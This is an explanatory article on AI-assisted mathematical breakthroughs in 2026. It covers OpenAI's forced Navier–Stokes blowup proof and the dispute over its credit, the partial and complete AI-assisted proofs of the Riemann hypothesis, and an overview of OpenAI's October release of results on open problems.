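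AI had also proved general statements before the unit distance result. GPT-5.4 Pro's solution to Erdős problem 1196, for instance, covers every primitive set. That problem was much less famous, so in May it was still reasonable to think AI might struggle to prove a major conjecture. Later results made this much harder to believe. noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* describes OpenAI results that include new constructions but also better upper limits for error-correcting codes of every size. AI then proved the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, and in November the Riemann hypothesis itself.

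When Gowers described his relief, he also bet that AI would soon solve many problems that would be hard to explain away as easier than expected. The Riemann hypothesis is especially hard to explain away. Most experts already believed it, and mathematicians had spent more than 160 years trying to prove it, so AI wasn't exploring a neglected side of the question.

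## How was the Navier–Stokes problem solved, and how much did the AI contribute?

The Navier–Stokes result, which OpenAI announced on 8 September 2026, is another counterexample, a single flow that breaks down. The proof is 166 pages long. The result also started a bitter argument over credit. OpenAI's staff had directed the agents, two mathematicians in Madrid had spent years on the same version of the problem, and two other researchers were already building on their work with the help of AI.

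### The equations and the four official versions

The Navier–Stokes equations apply Newton's second law to a fluid. If the density is constant, they are:

∂u/∂t + (u · ∇)u = −∇p + νΔu + f

∇ · u = 0

In these equations, u is the velocity at each point, p is the pressure, ν is the viscosity, and f is an outside force, such as gravity or the push of a propeller. The left side of the first equation is the acceleration of a small parcel of fluid. The first term is the change in velocity at a fixed place, and the second is the change from the parcel moving to a place where the velocity is different. The right side adds the push from high pressure towards low, the friction with neighbouring fluid, and the outside force. The second equation makes the fluid incompressible, so as much flows into any region as flows out.

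A singularity is a moment when the speed somewhere in the fluid grows without limit. Suppose the top speed at time t is 1/√(1 − t). It is 1 at the start, 10 at t = 0.99 and 100 at t = 0.9999, and has no value at t = 1. Real water can't do this because it is made of molecules, so at a singularity the equations no longer describe the fluid.

The term (u · ∇)u makes this possible in principle, because it multiplies the velocity by its own rate of change, so fast motion can produce faster motion. Viscosity counteracts this by evening out differences in speed. *Navier–Stokes Existence or Breakdown* (2026) explains that incompressibility also rules out the simplest kind of breakdown, in which fluid collapses into a point. In 1934 Jean Leray proved that solutions always exist in a generalised sense, but he couldn't show that they stay smooth.

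Charles Fefferman of Princeton wrote the official statement of the problem for the Clay Mathematics Institute. It has four versions, and proving any one of them is enough to solve the problem.

| Claim | In infinite space | In a box whose opposite faces join up |
|---|---|---|
| Without an outside force, every smooth starting flow stays smooth forever | A | B |
| With a smooth outside force allowed, some smooth starting flow breaks down | C | D |

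A and C don't contradict each other. It could have been true that fluids always stay smooth when nothing pushes them and that some smooth push can make them break down.

OpenAI's *Finite Time Blowup for Navier–Stokes* proves C. For any positive viscosity, it constructs a fluid flow that starts at rest and a smooth force that acts only within a bounded region. The fluid's top speed grows without bound as t approaches 1, but its total kinetic energy stays bounded. Since all the motion is in a bounded region, the same flow fits inside a box, which proves D.

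### A vortex that shrinks as it speeds up

It's easy to find a flow that breaks down if the force can be anything. You can choose any incompressible flow and pressure, then define f as whatever force makes the equation hold. The hard part is finding a flow whose velocity becomes infinite while f and all its derivatives stay finite, because the terms of the equation have to become enormous and still cancel almost perfectly.

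OpenAI's flow has a spinning column of fluid at its centre. The fluid spirals inwards and flows out up and down along the axis, which makes room for more to flow in. As it moves inwards it tends to spin faster, like a skater pulling in her arms, although viscosity carries some of the spin back out.

If τ is the time left before the singularity, the size and speed of the column change as follows:

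- The radius is proportional to τ^(1/2).
- The length is proportional to τ^(1/2 − h), where h is a fixed number between 0 and 1/100.
- The speeds around and along the axis are proportional to τ^(−1/2 − h).

Each time τ falls by a factor of 100, the column's radius shrinks tenfold and its length slightly less, so its volume shrinks nearly a thousandfold. The speed rises slightly more than tenfold, and the energy per unit volume slightly more than a hundredfold. The column's total energy therefore falls nearly tenfold, even as its speed goes to infinity. OpenAI compares the stretched column to spaghetti, but τ has to shrink by a factor of more than 10³⁰ for the ratio of length to width to double.

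Far from the axis, the fluid circles and slows down through friction, which requires no outside force. The difficulty is in the ring between the column and this outer region, where the two flows don't match and the force needed to join them becomes infinite as the singularity approaches.

The agents solved this by adding small ripples to the ring. The fluid that a ripple moves outwards spins faster than its surroundings, and the fluid it moves inwards spins more slowly. Both motions carry spin outwards, so the ripple has a net effect even though its velocity averages to zero, just as a sine wave averages to zero but its square averages to one half. Two families of ripples carry spin and vertical momentum in different proportions, and together they supply what the ring is missing.

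An exponentially small push from the outside force starts each ripple, which then grows by taking energy from neighbouring layers that turn at different speeds. This difference in speed also squeezes the ripple into finer and finer waves until viscosity damps it out. New ripples appear on ever smaller scales as the singularity approaches. A series of further corrections removes the remaining errors, leaving a smooth force.

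### The programme in Madrid

For years, most attempts to find singularities in fluids relied on computers. In 2013 Thomas Hou and Guo Luo simulated a frictionless fluid in a cylinder whose top and bottom halves spin in opposite directions, and found signs of a breakdown. Jiajie Chen and Hou later proved that this kind of breakdown happens, combining analysis with rigorous numerical estimates. But their fluid has a wall around it, which the Millennium problem doesn't allow.

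Luis Martínez-Zoroa began developing methods that need no computer in his 2021 doctoral dissertation, which Diego Córdoba supervised in Madrid. The two concentrated on the outside force, f. According to Scientific American, most experts leave f out of the equations because they assume it doesn't affect whether a breakdown happens.

Tao (2026), in *Finite time blowup with smooth forcing term for the incompressible porous medium*, explains their strategy:

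1. Start with a smooth flow and the smooth force that produces it.
2. Add a much finer layer of motion that starts out tiny. The coarse flow amplifies it exponentially, while the fine layer hardly affects the coarse flow in return.
3. Just before the time of the breakdown, the fine layer takes over. It then amplifies a still finer layer, and so on without end.

Every layer is smooth, but the infinite cascade has a singularity. Each layer leaves behind a small force, and together these forces can add up to a rough one. Suppose a layer with ripples of frequency k leaves a force of size 1/k^1.5. Each derivative multiplies the size by about k, so the first derivatives have size 1/k^0.5, which shrinks as the layers get finer, but the second derivatives have size k^0.5, which grows without limit. In 2023 the pair proved a breakdown for the Euler equations, which describe fluids without viscosity,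 using a force slightly rougher than the one in this example. For the total force to be smooth, the forces left by the layers must shrink faster than any power of 1/k.

They had managed to use a force that was smooth in space for one simpler system, a fluid seeping through a porous material. But in May, Córdoba, Laín-Sanclemente and Martínez-Zoroa (2026) still needed a rough force for a two-dimensional fluid of varying density, in *Vorticity blow-up for the 2D incompressible non-homogeneous Euler equations*. According to the summary line of Howlett's June article, *The million-dollar race to ‘blow up’ math’s hardest equations* (2026), new results challenged AI's promise on this problem and suggested "a more human path forward".

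Alpöge and Buckmaster were already using AI on that path. By mid-August they had proofs of a breakdown with a smooth force for both the Euler equations and the Boussinesq equations, which describe fluids driven by differences in temperature. With Matei Coiculescu, they also improved the porous-material result, which the three present as an adaptation of the Madrid techniques. Hours before OpenAI's announcement, Tao wrote that the method had a "high likelihood" of extending to Navier–Stokes. So the problem would probably have been solved soon without OpenAI, though still with help from AI.

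Alpöge and Buckmaster clearly relied heavily on the Madrid work, but OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof is less closely related to it, although Quanta Magazine said that both AI-assisted groups relied heavily on it. In the Madrid cascade, ever finer layers produce the singularity, whereas in OpenAI's flow one vortex produces it, and ripples fix the balance of momentum around the vortex and then die away. Both approaches address the forced version of the problem and use small ripples that a larger flow amplifies.

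The cascade is easier to recognise in the agents' other result. OpenAI's *Finite Time Blowup for the Euler Equation* describes a "parent" flow that amplifies a packet of waves to create a "child" flow, which becomes the next parent. The agents used no force here. They made the starting velocities of the finer waves so tiny that the infinite sum is still smooth. In this theorem, the velocity gradient becomes infinite, meaning that the velocity changes more and more abruptly from one point to the next.

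### What OpenAI's staff and agents each did

Only OpenAI has described the run first-hand. The model had been in training since 28 August. On 1 September, staff heard a rumour that someone had solved two Millennium problems, and they set their agents to work on all the open ones. The agents produced the Navier–Stokes proof on 5 September, and the Lean check ended the next day.

Press reports mostly agree with this account, but some of their figures are easy to misread. Quanta Magazine mentions the 50-hour Euler run, then the larger deployment on Navier–Stokes, and then a proof "after 88 hours". OpenAI counts the 88 hours from the launch of the first agents. If work on Euler began at about that time, the agents solved Navier–Stokes less than 40 hours after solving Euler. The magazine's figure of almost 5 million messages covers every problem, not just Navier–Stokes.

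The cost estimates are also consistent. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) reports that OpenAI executives told reporters that solving the problem cost "millions of dollars". Willison estimated that the whole effort cost $15 million, and at the same price per token, the tokens used on Navier–Stokes would cost $6.5 million.

OpenAI's staff chose the problems, decided when to concentrate on Navier–Stokes, and had Codex pass the best ideas between groups, including to the one that succeeded. They also switched the agents to a further-trained version of the model partway through.

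The agents came up with the vortex, the ripples and the proof that everything cancels, and GPT-6 Astra wrote the Lean version. OpenAI doesn't mention any person contributing a mathematical idea during the run, and says the later prompts drew on the agents' own intermediate results. The staff's choices still mattered, just as a group leader helps to solve a problem by telling everyone to drop other projects and passing the best ideas around, even without writing any of the proof. Nobody has published a run without this help, so there's no way to tell how much difference it made.

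Many of the ideas came from earlier research. OpenAI's paper cites work on unstable vortices, waves in shearing flows, and using fine oscillations to produce a required force within a fluid. The agents' achievement was to find a vortex for which all of these ideas work at once.

Specialists have since identified ideas in the proof that they could reuse. Lei and Ren (2026) published *A Simplified Proof of Finite-time Blowup of Navier-Stokes with Smooth Forcing* on 27 November, after a two-part explanation of the original. They credit OpenAI with two ideas in particular. One is a way to adjust the vortex in one region without disturbing it elsewhere, by keeping five totals of the flow unchanged. The other is a set of conditions under which two families of ripples can always supply the missing force. Lei and Ren also removed several stages of the construction and replaced an infinite sum of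 corrections with a finite procedure, which shows that the agents' proof was more complicated than necessary, as with the unit distance conjecture.

### The dispute over credit and data

By late November, people and AI had proved breakdowns in several settings.

| Made public | Who | Equations | Outside force |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa | Euler | Rough |
| 7 September 2026 | Alpöge and Buckmaster, with AI | Euler | Smooth |
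| 8 September 2026 | OpenAI's agents | Euler | None |
| 8 September 2026 | OpenAI's agents | Navier–Stokes | Smooth |
| 20 November 2026 | Alpöge, Buckmaster and Coiculescu, with AI | Euler | None |
| 20 November 2026 | Alpöge and Buckmaster, with AI | Navier–Stokes | None |

Buckmaster released a statement just before midnight on 7 September. He and Alpöge had been putting their drafts into Codex throughout the project. He said he had asked OpenAI whether it had trained its new model on those sessions. Staff told him the model didn't look up user data, but he got no answer about training. He found it suspicious that OpenAI had solved a forced version of the problem, which few people were working on, and he doubted that a model could solve it in a few days from the problem statement alone.

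He also objected to how OpenAI had treated the pair. By his account, staff first described the run as needing very little human input, and it emerged only later that a whole team had worked on it. He said OpenAI had proposed that he write up the Navier–Stokes result without Alpöge, who works at Anthropic, and that he refused. But he stressed that he didn't know whether OpenAI had used the pair's data and wasn't accusing anyone.

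Scientific American reported that OpenAI denied the allegations. OpenAI says that neither its researchers nor its agents saw the pair's work before it was public, and that nobody accessed specific user data to solve the problem. It acknowledges that the rumour prompted the effort, but says it only realised later whom the rumour was about. After the Lean check, staff contacted the pair, believing they had also solved Navier–Stokes, and offered a joint announcement recognising their priority. Staff then learned that the pair's result was for the forced Euler equations, for which OpenAI recognises their priority.

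OpenAI considers it unlikely that de-identified data from the pair's use of its products helped improve its models, but concedes that it can't rule this out.

The choice of a forced version is weak evidence of copying, since the official problem includes forced versions C and D and OpenAI tried all four versions. The rumour probably helped more, because in Gowers's terms "someone has just solved this" is a useful hint, especially to a company deciding where to spend millions of dollars. As OpenAI points out, the differences between the proofs count against direct copying. But the pair's sessions could still have made the model better at this kind of mathematics, and checking that would require OpenAI's training records. Axios sees a wider problem, because researchers need to know whether they can safely use AI companies' tools on unpublished work.

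People disagree less about Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa. Fefferman called them the heroes of the story, and Buckmaster said that Martínez-Zoroa deserves a Fields Medal. OpenAI's Euler paper discusses their results in some detail, but none of the Navier–Stokes paper's 16 references is to their work. They had led the work on forced breakdowns, so this omission is hard to justify, even though the mechanism is different. Martínez-Zoroa told Quanta Magazine, "It would have been nice to do this ourselves," and added that he was very happy for Buckmaster.

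### Does the outside force matter?

Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Helped Claim the 'Real' Navier-Stokes Proof* that many mathematicians regard the unforced equations as the real problem. If a fluid breaks down only under an elaborate external force, that force may be the cause.

The simplest reply is that version C explicitly allows a smooth force. Fefferman, who wrote it, said he was "thrilled that the problem was solved". (The Clay Mathematics Institute decides separately about the prize, which OpenAI says it doesn't intend to claim.)

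Another reply is mathematical. The force has to set the fluid moving, because the fluid starts at rest, but it does very little near the singularity. Lei and Ren show that the force and all its derivatives fade to zero at the point and time of the breakdown, faster than any power of the distance. If the fluid is already moving at the start, they can make the force as small as they like. They do this by choosing a start time shortly before the breakdown, when the vortex has already formed, and then rescaling the flow.

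Forces that make a flow break down aren't rare. In *Density of Forces Producing Navier–Stokes Blowup*, Cao, Chi and Nie (2026) take any smooth flow, calm the fluid in a small region and insert a shrunken copy of OpenAI's solution there. This makes the flow break down without changing its starting velocity. For a fluid that starts at rest, the required change in the force can be arbitrarily small by some measures of size, but not by stricter ones that give more weight to variations over short distances.

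None of this proved that a fluid can break down without an external force, so the objection was still reasonable in September. Alpöge and Buckmaster answered it on 20 November with a proof for the unforced equations, which they produced with heavy use of AI and formalized in Lean. Faisal reported the next day that they hadn't yet released a key numerical calculation. Their result contradicts version A's claim that solutions always stay smooth, which many mathematicians had hoped to prove.

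The new solution did not come through the Madrid cascade. It is "discretely self-similar", which means that the same pattern returns at regular steps, smaller and faster each time. Mathematicians had known since 1996 that, at least under standard conditions, an unforced flow can't break down by shrinking continuously while keeping exactly the same shape. Tao (2026) explains in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* that the proof starts with an approximate solution found numerically and then shows that an exact one lies nearby. He calls this one of the paths that experts expected to work.

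## How was the Riemann hypothesis proved?

A single counterexample was enough to settle the Navier–Stokes problem, but the Riemann hypothesis has none, so settling it required proving a statement about infinitely many zeros at once. In 2026, AI produced partial results in August and October, which took quite different directions, and a complete proof in November.

### The zeta function and the primes

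For any number s above 1, the zeta function is the sum

ζ(s) = 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + 1/4ˢ + …

When s is 2, this comes to about 1.645. Leonhard Euler found that multiplying the factors 1/(1 − 1/pˢ) for every prime p gives the same value. For s = 2, the factors for 2, 3, 5 and 7 are 4/3, 9/8, 25/24 and 49/48, and their product is about 1.595. *The Riemann Hypothesis, drawn* (2026), by Anthropic's model Fable 5.2, explains that the two versions agree because every whole number is a product of primes in exactly one way.

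In 1859 Bernhard Riemann let s be a complex number, σ + it, with real part σ and imaginary part t. The sum settles on a value only when σ is above 1, but there is exactly one way to extend the function to all other complex numbers (except 1) so that it stays differentiable. The extended function equals zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on, which are called the trivial zeros. All the nontrivial zeros lie in the critical strip, where σ is between 0 and 1, and they are symmetric about the critical line, σ = 1/2. If there is a zero at σ + it, there is also one at (1 − σ) + it. The Riemann hypothesis is that every nontrivial zero lies on the critical line. Riemann thought this very likely, made a few quick attempts to prove it and put it aside.

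The zeros matter because they control how evenly the primes are spread. A number near n has roughly a 1 in ln n chance of being prime, and adding up these chances gives an estimate of the number of primes up to x. There are 37,607,912,018 primes below a trillion, and the estimate is too high by only 38,263. Riemann's formula for the error contains a wave for each zero, and a zero with real part σ makes a wave whose height grows like x^σ. If every zero is on the critical line, the error never gets much above √x, which is a million when x is a trillion. A single zero with real part 0.9 would eventually push the error to around x^0.9. Any zero off the line has a mirror image across it, and one of the two has a real part above 1/2, so the hypothesis is in effect that the error is as small as it can be.

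The generalised Riemann hypothesis makes the same claim about Dirichlet L-functions, which are sums like 1 − 1/3ˢ + 1/5ˢ − 1/7ˢ + … with a repeating pattern in the numerators. Mathematicians use this one to study how many primes leave a remainder of 1 when divided by 4 and how many leave 3.

The table shows what each result of 2026 added for the zeta function, ignoring slowly growing factors in the last column.

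| Result | Zeros proved to be on the line | Real part of any others | Error in the count of primes up to x |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known before August | At least 41.6% | Anywhere between 0 and 1 | Below x, but not by a fixed power |
| August: Claude | At least 67.2% | Anywhere between 0 and 1 | No change |
| October: OpenAI | No change | From 1/8 to 7/8 | About x^(7/8) |
| November: Alpöge and Claude | All | There are no others | About x^(1/2) |

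### August: more zeros on the line

G. H. Hardy proved in 1914 that infinitely many zeros lie on the line. Atle Selberg showed in 1942 that the share of zeros on the line is above zero, and Norman Levinson showed in 1974 that it is at least a third. By 2020, refinements of Levinson's method had raised that minimum to five twelfths, just over 41.6%. *More than two thirds of the zeros of the Riemann zeta function* (2026), which names Claude as its sole author, recounts this history.

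Claude started from an argument that Hugh Montgomery published in 1973, rather than from Levinson's method. Montgomery's argument assumed the Riemann hypothesis, and Claude found a way to remove that assumption. It arranged information about the zeros in a large matrix. A matrix has eigenvalues, which measure how much it stretches space in particular directions. Each distinct zero on the line can account for one positive eigenvalue, while the two zeros in a mirror pair off the line can together account for only one.

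André Weil's formula connects the zeros to the primes, and Claude used it to calculate two totals without assuming anything about where the zeros are. For every 100 zeros, the eigenvalues add up to about 100 and their squares to about 133. At least 75 eigenvalues must therefore be positive, because with fewer, the squares would add up to more than 133. Suppose there were 30 pairs of zeros off the line. That would leave at most 40 zeros on the line, so there could be only 70 positive eigenvalues, fewer than the 75 required. The totals allow at most 25 pairs off the line, with the other 50 zeros on it.

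This simple version proves that at least half the zeros are on the line. Claude's sharper inequality raises this to two thirds, and choosing better functions to build the matrix raises it to 67.25%.

*Anthropic Searched the Riemann Hypothesis Using 31M Output Tokens*, an analysis of the published materials, points out that mathematicians had already reached 67.25% by assuming that all the zeros lie very close to the line. Claude removed that assumption by combining their work with a paper that Enrico Bombieri published in 2000. The number theorist James Maynard says in Scientific American's *No, Anthropic’s AI didn’t just solve math’s hardest problem* that the problem had needed "a new real idea" and that the result seems to provide one.

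According to Anthropic, Jarred Sumner, an employee who isn't a mathematician, asked Claude to "take a real stab" at the hypothesis. Claude tried 650 ideas, and none worked. Sumner told it to try again, and it spent a day and a half coordinating about 60 subagents (copies that each take on part of a task). The subagents ran thousands of numerical checks against known zeros and reviewed each other's arguments. The two sessions used 31 million output tokens. OpenAI's agents used about 4,000 times as many on Navier–Stokes.

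The 650 failures were useful because Claude had kept a record of 106 partly sound ideas, noting where each got stuck and what might revive it. The second session started from that record, and 12 hours later one leftover conclusion filled a gap in a new approach. One subagent then proved the bound of a half, and another raised it to two thirds. A reviewing subagent also found an error in the draft and suggested a fix.

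Sumner's messages were mostly variations on "keep going", so this is close to an A for autonomy on DeepMind's scale. But the one choice he made that mattered was to have Claude carry on after 650 failures.

None of this brought a proof of the hypothesis closer. Claude's paper shows that its method can't prove that more than about 68.2% of the zeros are simple (not repeated) without new information about the primes. More fundamentally, everything the method uses is also true of certain other functions that have zeros off the line, so the method can't prove that all the zeros of ζ are on the line.

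Even a proof that at least 99% of the zeros are on the line would have left room for counterexamples. It wouldn't have improved estimates of the number of primes either, because the size of the error depends on how far the farthest zero is from the line, not on how many zeros are on it.

### October: a wall at 7/8

The quasi-Riemann hypothesis is the claim that, for some fixed number B less than 1, no zero has a real part above B. Before October, mathematicians could prove only that the zeros stay away from the edge of the strip by a distance that shrinks to nothing as the imaginary part grows, so there might have been zeros arbitrarily close to the edge.

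OpenAI's proof, dated 30 September, was one of 377 results the company announced on 6 October. It gives B = 7/8, so the zeros of ζ can't have real parts above 7/8 or, by the mirror symmetry, below 1/8. *A conditional bound Λ≤0.13963 for the de Bruijn–Newman constant* (2026) quotes the full theorem, which also covers every Dirichlet L-function and the finite-order Hecke L-functions over Q(√−3).

The theorem doesn't prove that any more zeros lie on the line, but Maksym Radziwiłł of New York University told Quanta Magazine that "the vast majority of consequences" of the Riemann hypothesis already follow from it, in a sense. There are about 5 × 10⁷⁷ primes up to 10⁸⁰. Ignoring slowly growing factors, the full hypothesis limits the error in estimating this count to about 10⁴⁰, and OpenAI's theorem limits it to about 10⁷⁰. The theorem's limit is far weaker but still a tiny fraction of the total.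 For primes up to x, many arguments only need the error to be smaller than the total by a factor of some power of x.

What tends to suffer is the numbers in the conclusion. In 1976 Gary Miller used the generalised hypothesis to show that a certain test for primes is always fast. To be sure about a number n, it's enough to run the test with every base up to 2(ln n)². If B is 7/8, the limit rises to something like (ln n)⁸. Both are powers of the number of digits, so theorists would call both fast. For a 100-digit number, though, Miller's limit is about 100,000 bases and the weaker one is about 8 × 10¹⁸, which is hopeless in practice. (Since 2002 there has been a fast test that doesn't depend on any hypothesis.)

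The proof works in Q(√−3), the number field you get by adding √−3 to the ordinary fractions. *Zero-free half-planes for Hecke L-functions over number fields and Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) describes it as a "cubic-theta argument". Theta functions are highly symmetric functions that number theorists use to package arithmetic information, and the cubic ones carry information about cubes in this field. Getting back to ordinary numbers is the easy part, which *Improved zero-free half-planes for the quasi-Riemann hypothesis* (2026) sets out for all Dirichlet L-functions. In the simplest case, the field has its own zeta function, which is the product of two others:

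ζ(s) × (1 − 1/2ˢ + 1/4ˢ − 1/5ˢ + 1/7ˢ − …)

The second factor is finite everywhere, so the product is zero wherever ζ is zero. OpenAI had shown that the product has no zeros to the right of 7/8, so ζ has none there either.

Alexander Dunn of Georgia Tech called OpenAI's proof "a surprising synthesis of well-known ideas", although mathematicians had long expected that a proof would need new concepts. Dunn and Radziwiłł had pioneered some of those ideas. In 2021 they proved a conjecture about cubic Gauss sums, which are closely tied to cubic theta functions, by assuming the generalised Riemann hypothesis. OpenAI's proof uses some of their techniques to establish a weaker form of that hypothesis.

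Jared Duker Lichtman of Stanford thought it was the most significant result AI had produced in mathematics so far, "by quite a margin". Like Zhang's theorem on prime gaps, it is combinational in Boden's terms, and fundamental because it gives a finite answer where there had been none. It also partly resembles Move 37, since familiar tools worked where experts hadn't expected them to be enough. But nobody has said they considered this route and rejected it, as Tsimerman did with the unit distance problem.

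Others quickly built on the idea. On 12 October, *A quasi-Riemann hypothesis for Dedekind zeta functions* (Thorner, 2026) proved a similar theorem for the zeta function of every number field, though with B only 1/6,000 below 1. The AI system AxiomProver generated and checked the proof.

Improving the 7/8 was much harder. *Amplified moments and a refinement of the quasi-Riemann hypothesis* (2026) lists the early attempts, which lowered it to 0.874957 and then to 0.8748867, about 0.03% of the way to 1/2. Progress on a related constant, Λ, was similar. Λ measures how much you would have to smooth a version of the zeta function to bring all its zeros onto the line, and the Riemann hypothesis is equivalent to Λ being zero. OpenAI's theorem helped lower the best upper bound on Λ from 0.2 to 0.13963. From these papers, a proof of the full hypothesis would have seemed a long way off.

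### November: from finite fields to whole numbers

On Friday 20 November, Levent Alpöge put a four-page statement on his website announcing that he and Claude had a proof of the Riemann hypothesis and of the generalised hypothesis for Dirichlet L-functions. According to Quanta Magazine's *Transformation*, word got out when Tristan Buckmaster sent the statement to a friend, the mathematician Scott Armstrong, who posted a screenshot on X.

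The statement is the main evidence for how the proof came about. It gives a clear enough outline, but it has to be read with some care. It is full of jokes and private shorthand, and Radziwiłł found "nonsensical statements" in it. Alpöge, who works for the company that makes Claude, warns that he is paraphrasing Claude's own summary where Claude was the expert.

It starts with a simpler problem that mathematicians solved in the 1940s. An example is counting the solutions of y² = x³ + x + 1, where x and y run from 0 to 100 and numbers count as equal if they differ by a multiple of 101. A reasonable first guess is about 101 solutions. André Weil proved a version of the Riemann hypothesis for equations like this, which implies that the true count is within 2√101, or about 20, of that guess. The square root limits the error here as it does for the primes.

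Sergei Stepanov later found an easier way to prove such bounds. He constructed a polynomial that has a zero, repeated many times, at every solution. A polynomial of degree 1,000 has at most 1,000 zeros, counting repeats, so if each solution is a zero repeated 20 times, there can be at most 50 solutions. A higher number of repeats, called the multiplicity, gives a better bound.

Stepanov's method relies on detecting a polynomial's repeated zeros by differentiating it. The obstacle to using the method on the original hypothesis was that there is no obvious way to differentiate a whole number.

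Alpöge writes that he set out to combine two different ideas from the simpler problem. These seem to be Stepanov's method and a new argument, based on Fourier analysis, that gives a very short proof of Weil's theorem by keeping track of little more than a sign. His timeline, which Claude compiled, begins on 6 October with a determinant modelled on Stepanov's work. OpenAI announced its 377 results the same day, and the two events are probably connected, because Alpöge says he had recognised one of OpenAI's less prominent arguments as Stepanov's method without the multiplicity. On 20 October he switched to a weighted sum over the powers of primes, and the proof came together late on Sunday 15 November.

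Claude's most striking contribution was a replacement for multiplicity. A theta lift turns a function with one kind of symmetry into a function with another. Alpöge and Claude were studying chains of these lifts, in which each lift replaced one unit of multiplicity. Claude suggested a chain of √X lifts for a sum over primes up to X, a line Alpöge expected to make other mathematicians "fall out of their chairs". For primes up to a million, the chain would have a thousand lifts.

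It's easier to see why the length should be √X from the way the finished proof works:

1. The proof measures the volume that a family of lifted functions spans. The functions are small, and certain primes divide them many times over, which gives an upper bound on the volume.
2. A lower bound comes from a more elaborate version of the fact that a whole number other than zero has a size of at least 1.
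3. Both bounds contain the same enormous main term. Comparing them cancels it, so nobody ever has to calculate it. What's left is a limit on the remainder, the amount by which the weighted sum over primes can miss its expected value in one direction.
4. A criterion due to Edmund Landau shows that if the remainder is never much larger than √x, there are no zeros off the line.

Each lift strengthens the limit on the remainder, but the errors in the argument grow like the square of the number of lifts. In a simplified model with m lifts, m times the remainder is at most x + m², so the remainder is at most x/m + m. Using either one lift or x lifts gives a limit of x + 1, which is useless. The best choice is m = √x, which gives 2√x.

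### Who contributed what

Alpöge chose the problem. As a student he had secretly planned to attempt it decades later, and he tried to learn every tool that might be relevant. He also chose the two ideas and steered Claude to the setting where those ideas could be combined. From then on, he writes, Claude "far outpaced" him. The proof relies heavily on automorphic forms, the highly symmetric functions that theta lifts act on, and he admits he knows little about the more complicated kinds it needs. He also commented on how strange his uncertainty about the proof was, since he was announcing a complete argument before he had mastered the mathematics around it.

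On this account the result is a C on DeepMind's scale, with essential contributions from both humans and AI. That makes it less autonomous than the August bound, though far more important. The human and AI contributions are also harder to separate than in the Navier–Stokes run, where OpenAI's staff made decisions about groups and computing power but, as far as anyone has said, supplied no mathematics.

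### What people have extracted since

Alpöge released the proof only in Lean, as about 17 million lines in 175,187 files, and the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it the next day. *The Waring-Goldbach problem in short intervals under the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) notes that the library has five main theorems, one for the zeta function and four for Dirichlet L-functions.

The readable version of more than 250,000 pages that many reports mentioned was a joke. Alpöge, who finds large numbers very funny, said so on 23 November and apologised for the confusion, according to Le Fil IA's *« C’était une blague »* (2026), a summary of a report by the French site Numerama. He also admitted that the Lean code is full of rubbish, but said that it compiles. Claude does seem to have written some sort of "book", because Alpöge describes its opening theorem, which begins with the observation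 that a number other than 1/2 must be more or less than 1/2.

He expected the argument to get much shorter, and the formal version did within days. On 25 November Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, again working with Claude, posted a Lean proof of the same five theorems in about 76,000 lines, less than a 200th of the original length. They also posted a more readable edition of about 300,000 lines. Michael Rubinstein, a number theorist at the University of Waterloo, ran the short edition through six checkers, including Lean's own, and all accepted it.

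Turning the Lean proof into mathematics that people can follow is slower. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, gives a working guide to the zeta function case, written with help from Claude, Codex and Gemini. The guide grew from 164 pages on 21 November to 265 a day later. It shows how the hypothesis follows from one main inequality about the weighted sum over primes, then reduces that inequality to 13 statements in the language of classical number theory, none of which it proves outright. Readers can see how the parts fit together, but have to rely on Lean for most of them. *On a complete written proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) is a more ambitious attempt at a full version in ordinary prose, with more than 40 sections.

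Specialists' first impressions suggest why this is taking time. Terence Tao thought the proof appeared to use the full power of the Langlands programme, a large network of links between number theory and the study of symmetry. Filippo Nuccio, a number theorist who looked at a breakdown of the proof, said it contains basically everything the subject has produced in 50 years. Thomas Bloom found it more algebraic than OpenAI's October proof, which belongs to the analytic tradition of estimating sums. The two proofs differ enough that people who had learned the October one didn't have much of a head start.

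On 1 December, less than two weeks after the announcement, Jack Thorne gave a talk about the proof in Cambridge. Thorne is from outside Anthropic, and his own research is on several of the topics the proof uses. Hundreds of mathematicians came, and Plus Maths' *Jack Thorne on the proof of the Riemann hypothesis* reports that they barely fit in the lecture theatre. At the time, nobody had yet written out the whole proof in a form that people could check by hand.

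### Masullo's manuscript

A few hours after Alpöge's announcement, Ravi Vakil, president of the American Mathematical Society, posted a 940-page manuscript by Alessandro Masullo that proposes a proof of the generalised Riemann hypothesis. Masullo used no AI. Vakil wrote that Brian Conrad, a number theorist at Stanford, had been studying the manuscript closely for months, and that it was "so far looking good". The plan had been for Masullo to spend a year at Stanford polishing it before anyone announced it.

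Quanta Magazine reported that an earlier proof by Masullo didn't hold up, and that many number theorists were waiting for more scrutiny. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, writes that Masullo himself says the manuscript is far from ready and has a number of problems. The manuscript is still under review, and readers have reported several issues in it. The paper on the Waring–Goldbach problem doesn't rely on it.

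If the manuscript turns out to be correct, it would show that the problem didn't need AI, because people were about to solve it without any help from a machine. People were also about to solve Navier–Stokes, but with some machine help. Mathematicians would also have a 940-page proof that its author understands and can explain. The evidence of what Claude can do would be no weaker, since the manuscript wasn't public while Alpöge and Claude were working.

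## How broad is AI's mathematical ability, and where does it fall short?

Famous successes show little about how often AI fails, because companies rarely announce the problems their models fail to solve. OpenAI's release of 6 October 2026 is more informative because it covers hundreds of problems from most areas of mathematics, and the company also said how many it had tried.

### OpenAI's October release

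The release has 722 papers on 372 open problems. (Some counts give 377, perhaps because OpenAI's numbering reaches the high 370s but skips a few numbers, such as 123 and 163.) *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that the papers claim full solutions to 63% of the problems, or about 234, and solutions to special cases of another 27%. Only 78 of the 372 results are counterexamples.

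*OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), a guide to part of the release, lists 40 problems in theoretical computer science and 37 in combinatorics. The rest are in fields such as logic, probability, quantum computing, number theory, group theory and topology.

| Field | Result in plain words |
|---|---|
| Number theory and logic | No algorithm can tell, for every polynomial equation, whether it has a solution in fractions |
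| Computer science | A program with very little memory can't solve more problems by flipping coins |
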